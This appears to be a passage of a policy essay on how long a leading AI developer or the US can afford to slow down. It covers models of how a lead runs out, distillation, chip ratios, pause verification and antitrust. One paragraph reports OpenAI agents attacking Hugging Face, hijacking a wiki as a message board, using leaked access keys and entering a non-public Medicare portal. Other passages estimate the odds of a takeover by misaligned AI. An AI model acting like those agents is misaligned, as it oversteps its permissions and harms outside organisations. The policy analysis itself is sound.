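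The delays of 2026 rule out the strongest version of the claim about competition, that no company will ever give up time while its rivals carry on. They also fit Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which firms race while the risk is low but may keep pace with safety research once the risk is high. The companies weakened their commitments while the worst dangers were still hypothetical and began to delay after their models had attacked real targets.

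OpenAI gave up a few weeks of training and one release, and Anthropic has so far given up six weeks and an unknown number of launches. Neither company has clearly lost its place at the frontier as a result, so we can't infer from these delays what they would do if safety required a year's delay. If they slowed down mainly because misbehaving models are bad for business, they will probably stop slowing down when a model behaves well enough to sell but is still unsafe.

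## How long a leader can afford to slow down alone

A company that slows down alone stays ahead until a rival catches up, so it can treat its lead as a budget of time. It can spend that time all at once by stopping, or gradually by slowing down. The idea appears in Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail*, an early essay on the race with China: "Every month of lead will matter for safety too."

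### How a lead runs out

Suppose we count progress in months along the path the leader would follow at full speed. The leader is *L* months ahead and slows to a fraction *f* of that speed, while the follower moves at a fraction *r* of it. The gap then shrinks by *r* − *f* each month, so the lead lasts

*L* ÷ (*r* − *f*)

months. In each of those months the leader falls 1 − *f* of a month behind its own schedule. By the time the rival draws level, the slowdown has delayed dangerous AI by

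*L* × (1 − *f*) ÷ (*r* − *f*)

months. The table shows what this gives for a nine-month lead. The numbers are only illustrative.

| Rival's speed | Leader's speed | How long the lead lasts | Delay gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 (full stop) | 9 months | 9 months |
| 1 | 0.5 | 18 months | 9 months |
| 0.8 | 0 (full stop) | 11 months | 11 months |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 30 months | 15 months |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | It never runs out | About 2.4 months a year |

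A leader facing a fully independent rival that is just as fast gains nine months however it uses them. If the rival is slower, the leader does better to use up its lead gradually, because its natural speed advantage then has more time to accumulate.

This assumes that the rival's speed stays the same when the leader slows down. That is reasonable if the rival is slow because it has few chips. But a rival that gets some of its progress by copying the leader will slow down too, because it will have less to copy. Suppose a rival keeps pace with the leader at full speed, but only a share *h* of its progress is its own, and the rest falls in proportion to the leader's speed. The delay is then *L* ÷ *h*, whatever speed the leader chooses. For a nine-month lead, that is 11 months if 80% of the rival's progress is its own and 18 months if half is.

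If the leader stopped today, though, its model would still be nine months ahead of the rival's, so the rival could keep learning by copying it for a while. The last part of the gap should take the longest to close.

### How long the leads are

Amodei estimated in November 2026 that American companies are usually within a few months of each other and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds 6–12 months. Dan Wang, writing in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* the same month, put the American lead at six to nine months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long models that anyone can download take to match proprietary models' earlier scores, and finds a smaller gap. By this measure, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind on 3 December.

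The size of the gap between US and Chinese models depends heavily on the test. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a report by the American think tank SCSP, uses an Epoch AI index that combines more than 50 benchmarks. On that index, the gap fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, then widened to about 9 by November 2025. A later comparison put Claude Fable 5 at 163 and Kimi K3 at 158.

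The Chinese AI entrepreneur Qi Ruifeng (祁瑞峰, 2026), in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why Are American Models Ahead Again?"), discusses a ranking by the firm Artificial Analysis that shows a much wider gap. The best American models score 65, 62 and 62, and Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 47. But in late October Artificial Analysis had added more real software engineering, scientific research and hard reasoning to its tests. Kimi ranked fourth in the world under the old tests and now ranks twelfth. Qi thinks the new tests exposed a gap that the old ones had missed. If he is right, the American lead is largest in the skills that matter most for automating AI research, and 93 days is probably too low.

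Public scores can also be misleading because they cover only released models. Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models, so its real lead may be longer than public scores indicate.

American companies have much shorter leads over one another. According to *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), the AI Futures Project had expected leading labs to be three to nine months apart, but when it graded its forecasts for 2025, it found the gap was closer to zero to two months. A company two months ahead of an equally fast rival can delay its work by two months before the rival catches up. Anthropic's six-week training delay used up very little of such a lead, because its other research continued.

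### What rivals take from the leader

tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, argue that people should ask what the gap would be if the United States slowed down. They divide Chinese capabilities into two parts. The homegrown part comes from China's own chips, researchers and data. The American part comes from smuggled chips, espionage, returning employees, training tasks bought from American suppliers, help from American models in doing research, and distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. They consider distillation especially important because it plausibly matters a lot and companies can do something about it.

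Anthropic says that four Chinese companies made at least 44.8 million exchanges with its Claude models through roughly 49,000 fraudulent accounts. SCSP says that customers in China reach American models through "transfer stations", intermediaries that hide the user's identity. The Chinese company MiniMax reportedly switched nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within a day of its release. A rival that moves this quickly benefits from each release almost as soon as paying customers do.

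These figures are Anthropic's allegations, and they don't show how much the exchanges helped. Anthropic attributed 28.8 million exchanges to operators affiliated with Alibaba but only 3.4 million to Moonshot, which makes Kimi, the highest-ranked Chinese model. The counts cover different periods, but they suggest that the number of exchanges is a poor guide to what a company gains from them. SCSP acknowledges that Chinese engineers have made real advances of their own, and that benchmark scores can't separate these from the effects of distillation.

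Distillation raises *r* and shortens *L*, but it mainly helps a rival catch up, because a company can't easily use it to surpass the model it is copying. The leader can limit distillation by catching fraudulent accounts or by not releasing its best models, although it would lose sales by holding them back. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post thought that Anthropic and OpenAI had made distillation much harder and that Chinese companies had started to fall behind as a result. The commenter thought this helped to explain why American companies now felt able to slow down.

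Theft is a bigger threat than distillation to a company that wants to use its lead to slow down. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who copies them has the model. Distillation takes months, but stealing the weights could erase a nine-month lead overnight. The thief would still need chips to run the model widely and to train its successor, so a country with few chips would gain less. A rival that steals the leader's algorithms can use them to train better models of its own and may eventually overtake the leader.

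A company with poor security should therefore use the first part of its lead to protect its weights, since it may lose the rest to theft. Slowing down also leaves less to steal. In August, Lifland and colleagues gave this as one reason for the United States to slow its own companies even without a treaty, since Chinese companies would then have weaker American models to distil and worse algorithms to take.

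Chip controls, the American rules that restrict sales of advanced chips to China, mostly affect how fast a rival can advance through its own work. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* explains why China can't quickly replace those chips. China's main chipmaker, SMIC, gets lower yields and worse performance than the leading Taiwanese factories, which depend on an extremely complex machine that only one Dutch company makes. The forecasters expected that SMIC would still be catching up in 2027–2028 and that China would rely partly on smuggling.

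These controls protect a leader less if it stops completely than if it only slows down. In an older forecast, CNAS, a security think tank in Washington, estimated that the cost of training a model to a given level of capability falls about 1,000-fold in five years, or fourfold a year. If the leader stops, even a rival with poor chips will be able to afford to match it before long. If the leader keeps advancing slowly, the rival has to pay for each further advance too.

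Anthropic has published two scenarios for 2028. In one, the United States tightens its chip controls, disrupts distillation and keeps its lead. In the other, it does neither, and Chinese companies catch up. Anthropic expects the first to give a better chance of engaging China on safety. Anthropic has a commercial interest in stopping other companies from copying its models, but that doesn't make the scenarios implausible.

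### Counting the lead in chips

Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, an analysis for Forethought, that the United States can slow down without endangering national security because it has about nine times as much AI compute as China. He considers this advantage worth several years and thinks months are the wrong measure of the American lead. He assumes that slowing down is good for safety, and the slowdown he has in mind, such as a compute cap, would let companies keep selling and using AI. Wang estimates the compute ratio at about seven, and Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* made a similar argument in November 2025 using a figure of ten.

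The United States divides its chips among more big companies, so Parrack estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese one. Because some experiments have to wait for the results of others, Parrack thinks this makes research only about 1.9 times as fast when both labs have equally capable AI. That is close to the square-root rule Gan used. The American lab could match its rival's speed with less than a third of its research compute. Or it could use twice as much as its rival, keep extending its lead, and still have more than 40% of its research compute left for safety and security.

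If a Chinese lab working alone would move at 1 ÷ 1.9, or 53%, of American speed, we would expect the gap to have grown steadily. It hasn't, perhaps partly because Chinese labs copy American work. A follower also wastes less effort, because the leader has already shown what works. If Chinese labs have been roughly keeping pace but would fall to 53% without American progress to draw on, they would take 17 months to cover a nine-month lead.

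The lead in months may come largely from the lead in chips. Epoch AI's best guess is that the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold a year. At that rate, a lab with the same algorithms as its rival but 3.5 times less compute would reach each level about six and a half months later, which is close to the actual gap. If the leader paused until its rival caught up and then resumed with all its chips, it could regain part of its lead. That would be harder if the lead had come from a few secret ideas.

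Parrack next turns from improving AI to using it. If the two countries' models were equally good, the United States could run about nine times as many AI workers, enough to set several AI defenders against every attacker. The ratio could rise if both countries put the same amount of compute into research. Suppose China has one unit of compute and the United States has nine. If each puts half a unit into research, the United States has 8.5 units left to China's 0.5, or 17 times as much. But having more AI workers helps less if the other side's AI is much more capable, which is what people who fear losing the race worry about.

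He also thinks a slower pace might reduce overall speed only a little, just as a long-distance runner does better by not sprinting. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have set OpenAI back by weeks to months. Besides attacking Hugging Face, its agents took over a German software wiki to use as a message board, pulled census data with access keys they had found online, and got into a non-public Medicare statistics portal in Australia. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of such activity. If slower development had prevented all this, OpenAI would have saved some of the lost time. That could offset a mild slowdown, but not a year at half speed, which would lose six months.

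Parrack considers three ways the argument could fail. One is that China might pool its compute when the United States can't. If China has a ninth of America's compute, it has at most a tenth of the world's. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic and OpenAI together had 15–20% of the world's compute at the end of 2025, an average of 7.5–10% each. A single project using every AI chip in China would therefore have about as much compute as one leading American lab, and the 1.9-fold advantage would disappear. But China would have to take those chips from all their other users, and American labs would probably notice and could move more of their own chips back to research.

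Export controls might also fail while the United States is going slowly. Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* summarises an estimate that the American advantage could range from 1.7-fold to 30-fold depending on these controls. The table applies the square-root rule to a nine-month lead, assuming the leader stops completely and the rival copies nothing.

| Leader's compute advantage | Rival's speed | Delay gained |
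|---|---|---|
| 30 to 1 | 0.18 | 49 months |
| 9 to 1 | 0.33 | 27 months |
| 3.5 to 1 | 0.53 | 17 months |
| 1.7 to 1 | 0.77 | 12 months |

The higher figures are surely too optimistic, because rivals copy, but the differences between the rows are large. A leader who relies on chips needs the controls to last as long as the slowdown. China's difficulties with chipmaking should protect a slowdown of a year or two much better than one of ten years.

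The United States might still lose its lead by accident. Before the take-off it could probably recover, since a lab three months behind but working 1.9 times as fast would catch up in a little over three months. During the take-off, however, a rival whose better model doubled its research speed would cancel the whole 1.9-fold advantage, so the United States would have to notice that it had fallen behind before the rival had such a model.

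The argument supports a slowdown by the United States as a whole much better than one by Anthropic or OpenAI alone, because neither company has close to nine times the other's compute.

### Plans for spending a lead

Scott Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, describes what a careful leader could do if there is no global pause. The leader would stay in front until AI was just short of superintelligence, then pause for as long as its lead allowed and use its very advanced models for alignment research. It would release a superintelligence, which it hoped was aligned, at the last moment before a less careful company could overtake it. People call this "burning the lead". If several careful companies were in front, they could pause together for the length of their joint lead.

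The plan puts the extra months where they probably help most. It is also dangerous, as Alexander says, because it leaves the leader working with the riskiest models against a deadline that a rival sets. He defends it against the view that every careful company must stop now and raise awareness, whatever its rivals do. A company that has already stopped won't have a lead to give up when doing so would be most useful.

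OpenAI's 2018 charter offered another way to lengthen a lead. OpenAI promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that shared its values, and start assisting it, if that project came close to building AGI first. Suppose the leader is two months ahead of the second company and eight months ahead of the third. If the second company joins it, the leader can slow down for eight months instead of two before another company catches up. But the second company has to agree that the leader is both safe enough and close enough to success, and companies that are zero to two months apart can easily disagree about who is in front. Anthropic's February 2026 policy covers the leader's side instead, committing Anthropic to a delay in some circumstances while it has a significant lead.

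AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends an international deal to delay superintelligence until 2040, but it also sketches what the United States might do without one. In Plan B, the president merges the major American labs into one project, and the country sabotages China's AI programme and uses the longer lead for safety work. In Plan C, the leading lab uses part of its lead for safety work, without sabotage or domestic regulation. Plan C+ adds regulation, and Plan D is a race at nearly full speed. Hamamoto reports Lifland's estimates for each plan, assuming the United States attempts it from early 2029. Take-off here means the period from the automated coder to AI capable of taking over.

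| Plan | Length of take-off | Chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI |
|---|---|---|
| B | About 3 years with physical sabotage, 2 with cyberattacks | 50% |
| C+ | About 1.5 years | 45% |
| C | About 1.1 years | 40% |
| D | About 1 year | 25% |

Lifland is not at all confident in the exact numbers, but he gives Plan C a chance of success 15 percentage points higher than Plan D's, even though it lasts only about a month longer. He must expect much of the benefit to come from the care a company takes, not just from the extra time. His co-authors disagree sharply about Plan C. Larsen and Kokotajlo put the chance of a misaligned takeover at roughly 70%, while Ryan Greenblatt puts it at about 20%.

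Plan B lowers *r* by force, through sabotage. It could buy more time than Plan C, but both sides might escalate towards war, and a government could easily carry out the sabotage and then not slow down. The people who proposed the plan consider it significantly worse than a deal. Chip controls and better security also slow a rival down, with less risk of war.

### When a leader can afford to slow down

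Whether a particular leader can afford it depends on six conditions:

- The lead has to be longer than the safety work takes. A few months may be enough to secure a model's weights or correct a known fault. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and that the American lead over China is "nowhere near that long".
- The leader's security has to be good enough that nobody can steal the lead while it waits. Parrack cites a 2024 RAND report for his view that frontier labs are not on track to protect themselves against a state, and would probably need help to do so.
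- Rivals should depend on the leader for much of their progress, or be short of chips. If they are fast and independent, the leader can gain no more than the length of its lead.
- The safety cost has to be low enough to keep paying. Strange Loop Canon's summary puts the cost of safety regulation at no more than 1–2% of training costs. By the square-root rule, losing 2% of research compute costs under four days a year. Losing 20% slows research by about 11%, and a nine-month lead over an equally fast rival would then last about seven years. A two-month lead would last about a year and a half.
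- The leader needs money to continue. A compute cap that lets a company go on serving customers is easier to afford than a halt to releases. Investors may also be more patient than companies fear. Anthropic's shares rose when it announced its training delay, although Parekh notes that they had fallen below their $83 offer price only the week before.
- The leader has to know that it is ahead, although its rivals may have models they haven't released. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post imagined a company that thinks AI has an 80% chance of going well if it builds it quickly and a 60% chance if a rival does. Suppose a delay would raise the 80% to 85%. The company should then take the delay only if the chance of losing first place by doing so is below 20%.

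## What changes when rivals slow down together

A company can accept a much longer delay if its rivals delay too. For the company whose delay would raise the chance of AI going well from 80% to 85%, the only reason to refuse was the risk of losing first place. That risk almost disappears if every rival slows down equally.

The effect on the lead depends on the terms, though. Suppose the leader is nine months ahead of an equally fast follower, and the two make a one-year agreement.

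| What they agree | The leader's lead after a year |
|---|---|
| Both stop where they are | 9 months |
| Both work at half speed | 9 months of progress, which takes 18 months to cover at half speed |
| Nobody goes beyond the leader's present level | None |

Under the common ceiling, the follower spends nine months catching up and then waits alongside the leader. Leaders will therefore prefer that everyone stop or slow down at the same time, while followers will prefer a ceiling. This matters most between the United States and China, because an agreement that preserves the current ranking of developers also keeps China second.

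Any joint slowdown leaves other difficulties. Each side needs to know that the others have really slowed down, developers outside the agreement may carry on, and whatever builds up during the slowdown may cause a jump when the agreement ends.

### What the employees asked for

The statement *Pacing the Frontier* came out on 28 July 2026, less than two weeks after Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems. Its 1,386 signatories include Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, Google DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg, and Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence. They warn that automated AI research could advance AI beyond people's ability to understand or control it. They write that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the tools for slowing everyone down do not exist yet. They ask the US government to "support an international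 effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for a joint slowdown.

Nolan (2026) pointed out in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the workers do not ask any company to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told her that they did not want a pause but wanted to be able to slow down later, with a third party's support.

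A statement like this can still help. If the race is a stag hunt, each company mainly needs confidence that the others would stop too. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement helps make it common knowledge that coordination may be needed. He also wanted companies to start designing the arrangements before the government got involved. Sutskever warned that pacing works only if it is international, and that "a bad implementation can make things worse".

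*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI companies all endorsed slower development within nine hours on 12 September. Anthropic had already written in June that it expected to slow down or pause if other frontier developers verifiably did the same. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he did not think this was a genuine call to slow down. His doubt is reasonable, because a company can make such a promise without having to act on it while nobody can verify a slowdown. If somebody develops a way to check, the companies will have to keep their promises or explain why they haven't.

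### Amodei's three steps

In his September essay, Amodei proposed a plan with three steps: embedded evaluators, coordination among democracies, and global coordination. The steps need not happen strictly in order.

Embedded evaluators are outside experts, from organisations such as METR, who have roughly the same access to a company as its employees. They would have offices, access badges and company laptops, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). They would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trains its models and how the finished models behave. Anthropic immediately committed to embedding evaluators, and Altman said OpenAI would follow.

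Evaluators could make a company's promise to slow down believable to its rivals. A company that distrusts a rival may still trust an evaluator who works in the rival's building and can confirm that the promise has been kept without revealing the rival's research. Karpf doubts that evaluators can restrain a company without the threat of a government penalty. But if rivals had agreed to slow down together, a bad report would carry its own penalty, because the other companies would have no reason to keep their own promises.

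Next, frontier companies in democratic countries would agree, with help from their governments, on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. This would address the closest part of the race, since the leading American companies are often less than two months apart, but it would leave out China. The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* argues that governance can't stop there if the risks are as large as Amodei describes. It calls for the United Nations General Assembly to start work on verification before the next major leap in capability, using methods that arms inspectors developed for rivals who did not trust each other. A few American companies could probably reach an agreement much sooner than the General Assembly could, but it would last only as long as their joint lead.

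In the final step, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei thinks the easiest agreement would ban a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. An agreement to test models before release, perhaps through a global standards body, would be harder, and a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement would be hardest. He argues that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage, and compares such a limit to Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers but left each country able to deter the other.

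An agreement to slow AI development would need closer inspection than many missile treaties did. A country that secretly built a few extra missiles gained little, because its enemy could still retaliate, but one that secretly developed AI faster than agreed would get systems that are better at AI research, which would help it get further ahead. Governments could also count missile silos from satellites, but a photograph of a data centre does not show what its chips are doing.

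Neither government welcomed the idea. Forlini (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* that President Trump thought the only guardrail the country needed was a strong and smart president. China's foreign ministry called the American discussion "fear-mongering". Many people in China saw the proposals as another attempt, like the chip controls, to keep the American lead. A technology policy adviser told Forlini that President Xi wanted a serious dialogue about frontier model safety, but that the two countries had not even agreed on which models to test or how.

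When Trump and Xi met later that month, they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The channel requires less of either side than even the easiest agreement on Amodei's list, but it gives officials a reason to keep talking. Two governments that tell each other about accidents may come to agree about how dangerous the technology is.

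### Pausing first, to open talks

The AI Futures Project thinks an agreement with China is much more urgent than Amodei does. In his reply to Amodei's November essay, Lifland notes that Amodei thinks the right choices could make the risks "very small" but that he hardly mentions international coordination. Lifland thinks researchers need many years, even with AI's help, to learn with high confidence how to align superintelligence. The American lead is far too short to provide that time, so it would probably have to come from a deal.

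His group therefore wants the United States to pause AI research and development first, to show that it is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. The United States would restart, slowly, only if the talks failed and China insisted on racing.

Amodei rejects a pause because he wants to prevent authoritarian states from building powerful AI first, values the benefits of AI, and believes developers can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this. Both men accept that China must not win a race, so they disagree mostly about how long it will take to make AI safe. If an extra year or two is enough to reduce the risk greatly, as Amodei hopes, a slowdown by American companies could provide much of that time, but if ten years are needed, they can't gain nearly enough time by themselves.

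They also disagree about whether stopping first would help the talks. A professor at the University of Hong Kong told Forlini that Amodei's essay was a self-serving attempt to hang on to a vanishing lead. That criticism would be harder to make of a pause that used up part of the lead. But a country that has already stopped can't offer to stop in exchange for concessions, although it can threaten to start again.

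The time needed to negotiate is a bigger problem. Anthropic has suggested the treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model for an AI agreement, but the talks that produced it began in 1981 and ended in 1987. If the United States paused with a nine-month lead over China, and China could advance just as fast independently, American negotiators would have nine months before China caught up, and China could gain by dragging out the talks. The plan looks better if China depends heavily on American models, or if the two sides can quickly reach a simple temporary agreement and leave the details for later.

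### When only some developers stop

In *AI pause will likely backfire*, Belrose made the main objection to a partial pause. She thought governments would almost certainly fail to agree on a worldwide pause, because each could gain enormous economic and military benefits by refusing to sign, or by signing and cheating. The worldwide ban on chemical weapons did not reassure her, since powerful AI would be far more useful than those weapons. She therefore asked what would happen if some Western countries paused and the rest of the world carried on.

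She expected governments outside the pause to invest heavily in AI to get ahead while they could. The researchers who cared least about safety would join developers in those countries, perhaps remotely, and others would set up illegal labs at home. Companies that obeyed the law would look for gaps in its definition of a frontier model. Safety researchers might need official approval for their experiments, which would slow them down. As the outsiders caught up, the pausing countries would face pressure to lift the pause quickly, or might even be tempted to go to war to stop the outsiders. The frontier would keep advancing, but with less careful people in charge.

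People can hold this objection without thinking that AI is safe. Someone who would support an immediate worldwide halt to frontier research can still fear a pause that stops only the most careful developers, or one that stops large training runs while chips and algorithms keep improving.

As Lifland and colleagues argue, a purely American slowdown would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have less to copy and steal. Belrose had assumed that countries outside a pause would continue at a steady, somewhat reduced pace. Suppose American companies work at half speed, and a Chinese rival nine months behind gets half of its progress by copying them. The rival slows to three quarters of its former speed and takes three years to catch up. If it copied nothing, it would keep its former speed and catch up in a year and a half.

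The reply is strong for a slowdown of a year or two, but it does not remove the objection. If the Americans slow down for long enough, any rival that makes some progress of its own will overtake them. With less to copy from American models, China might also invest more in its own research and come to depend less on copying.

There are fewer potential outsiders now than Belrose feared. Frontier training takes so many chips that an agreement between the United States and China would cover nearly everyone who could do it today. That would change as chips got cheaper. At the rate Epoch AI has measured, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost less than $20 million in ten years, even without better algorithms. Many more countries and companies could then afford one, and inspectors would have a much harder job.

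Belrose opposes even a successful worldwide pause because she thinks the institutions needed to enforce it would make permanent global tyranny too likely. Inspecting a limited number of enormous data centres need not lead to anything like that. But if dangerous training runs could eventually fit in an ordinary office building, inspectors would need the power to search office buildings. This is a particular difficulty for anyone who thinks safety needs a very long pause.

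The politics behind a partial pause also affect how much good it does. If Congress passed a moratorium with broad public support, to last until developers could show that the risk was low, other governments might take the danger more seriously, and some might join. An executive order that the next president was likely to cancel would persuade few other governments, and companies would spend the pause preparing for its end.

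### How rivals could check one another

A joint slowdown needs something that inspectors can measure. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that companies regularly report how they divide their compute between capabilities research, safety research and serving customers. Outside auditors, ideally with government support, would check that each report covered all the company's chips and matched what they were doing.

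Companies could then prove to each other that, say, only 15% of their compute went to capabilities research, without revealing what the research was about. This would reduce two dangers in Fudenberg and Koh's models, that firms hide their newest AI systems and that they learn too late that a rival has stopped.

Lifland argues that nearly every plan for pacing needs such audits, including plans that do not mention compute. Unless auditors know what a company's chips are doing, they can't confirm, for example, that it is observing a waiting period or obeying a rule to stop training until it has certain safeguards in place. Lifland says he has medium confidence in these arguments.

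The share of compute that rivals spend on research would not be enough to show whether they had slowed down, because their total compute could keep growing. In Larsen and Dean's example, a company cuts research from 64% to 15% of its compute. If the company's total compute tripled every year, as the world's stock did in 2025, it would have as much research compute as before the cut after about 16 months. Rivals would therefore need to agree on an amount of research compute, or lower the share as the total grew. They would also need to test how capable their models were, because better algorithms get more from the same chips.

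Audits would be much easier to arrange between American companies than between countries. The companies answer to the same courts, and several have already accepted the idea of outside evaluators. China and the United States would each have to let foreigners, or an organisation that both trusted, inspect data centres that may also be used for military work. Constellation Research's *My internal monologue reading Anthropic's big idea posts* quotes Anthropic's promise to help build systems to show whether developers around the world had really stopped, and to prevent a bad actor from using a joint slowdown to get ahead in secret. Nobody has yet shown that such a system works between rival countries, which is the best reason to start with companies, where the methods could be tested first.

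### Whether companies may agree to slow down

American antitrust law could stop companies from agreeing to pause together. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade, and when competitors agree to limit output, courts usually condemn the agreement without considering the reasons for it. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) says that a joint pause might count as an agreement of this kind. Even if a court did consider the reasons, it might not accept safety as a defence. The Supreme Court rejected that defence when an association of engineers used it to justify a ban on competitive bidding.

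The legal risk depends on how the pause is designed. A company that decides by itself to pause makes no agreement, so it faces little risk. A formal contract to pause together is the riskiest design. If each company signs its own contract with a shared auditor, who tests its models and triggers pauses, the arrangement is easier to defend but still risky. Firm commitments, verification and penalties for cheating make a pause more likely to work, but they also help to prove that the companies made an agreement.

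ABC News reported Altman's view that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. That is compatible with Felstead's analysis, since companies can admit evaluators, publish audits and slow down on their own. The cleanest way to get a binding joint pause would be a law requiring frontier developers to stop at specified levels of danger, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring. Felstead thinks Congress is unlikely to pass such a law soon. In the meantime, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could publish guidance on which safety agreements they would judge by their reasons and effects.

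### How a joint pause should end

A joint pause can end on a fixed date, or its limits can be lifted gradually. A fixed date is easier to agree on because governments will more readily commit to twelve months than to an unknown number of years, companies can plan around the date, and people who fear that a temporary ban will become permanent have some protection.

If rivals agreed to pause until a fixed date, they would have to choose it without knowing when the safety work would be finished. Developers would also spend the last months preparing the largest training runs they could, each expecting the others to start as soon as the pause ended. And as the date approached, a developer would have less to lose by cheating, because the agreement was about to end anyway.

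A gradual lifting avoids the sudden start, but it takes time. Suppose the pause has stored up *b* months of normal progress, and a rising limit then lets capability grow at *k* times its normal speed. Chips and algorithms keep improving at their normal speed in the meantime, so developers use up the backlog after

*b* ÷ (*k* − 1)

months. The table shows the results for a backlog of 12 months.

| Growth the limit permits | Time until the backlog is gone |
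|---|---|
| No limit after a fixed date | None, because developers jump 12 months ahead as fast as their chips allow |
| Twice normal speed | 1 year |
| 1.5 times normal speed | 2 years |
| 1.25 times normal speed | 4 years |
| Normal speed | The backlog never goes |

Belrose objected that lifting a pause gradually can't fully solve the problem, because developers would still advance faster than they would have without a pause. The formula supports this, since developers can't use up a backlog at normal speed. But governments can choose how much faster developers advance. At 1.25 times normal speed, researchers would still have most of the usual time with each new model. Governments would have to enforce that limit for another four years, with the rivals monitoring each other throughout.

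A smaller backlog would make this easier, since halving it would halve the time needed at any given speed. This is one reason Lifland wants to slow research on algorithms as well as training runs. Another is that other countries may steal the algorithms that pile up unused.

Lifland and colleagues suggest a complete halt on improving frontier models only as a stopgap, followed by a restart in stages. When work resumes, companies might have to use at least 70% of their compute to serve customers and at least 25% for safety research whose code and results they publish, leaving no more than 5% for everything else. By the square-root rule used earlier, a company that had been using 64% of its compute for capabilities research would restart at about 28% of its former speed. The government would adjust the minimums based on how capable it found the models were becoming.

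The forecasters would eventually like independent assessors to estimate the danger directly, with a limit such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month. A company that stayed just below that limit for a year would run a total risk of about 11%. The forecasters admit that such estimates are subjective and would be easy for an incompetent or malicious government to misuse. The advantage is that developers could advance whenever they had a strong argument that it was safe, and would have a reason to look for safer methods.

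Biologists once ended a pause in stages like these. In 1974 they voluntarily stopped some kinds of genetic engineering experiments. The next year they met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of them, with stricter precautions for the riskier ones. They had much less money at stake than AI companies do, and no government believed that the first country to finish the experiments would dominate the others.

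How a pause ends could also determine which countries sign on to it. The United States has several times as much AI compute as China, so American companies could advance further if all limits ended at once. China therefore has a strong reason to insist on lifting the limits gradually. The United States also has a reason to want this, since China may build many more chips during a long pause.

Anthropic has written that a credible pause must specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates". The agreement also needs a default in case the parties can't agree on whether to lift the pause. Any one country could prolong the pause forever if lifting it required everyone's consent, or end it and release the whole backlog if everyone had to agree to renew it. The limit could instead rise slowly on a published schedule unless the parties agreed to hold it or raise it faster, so a failed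 negotiation would lead to slow growth.
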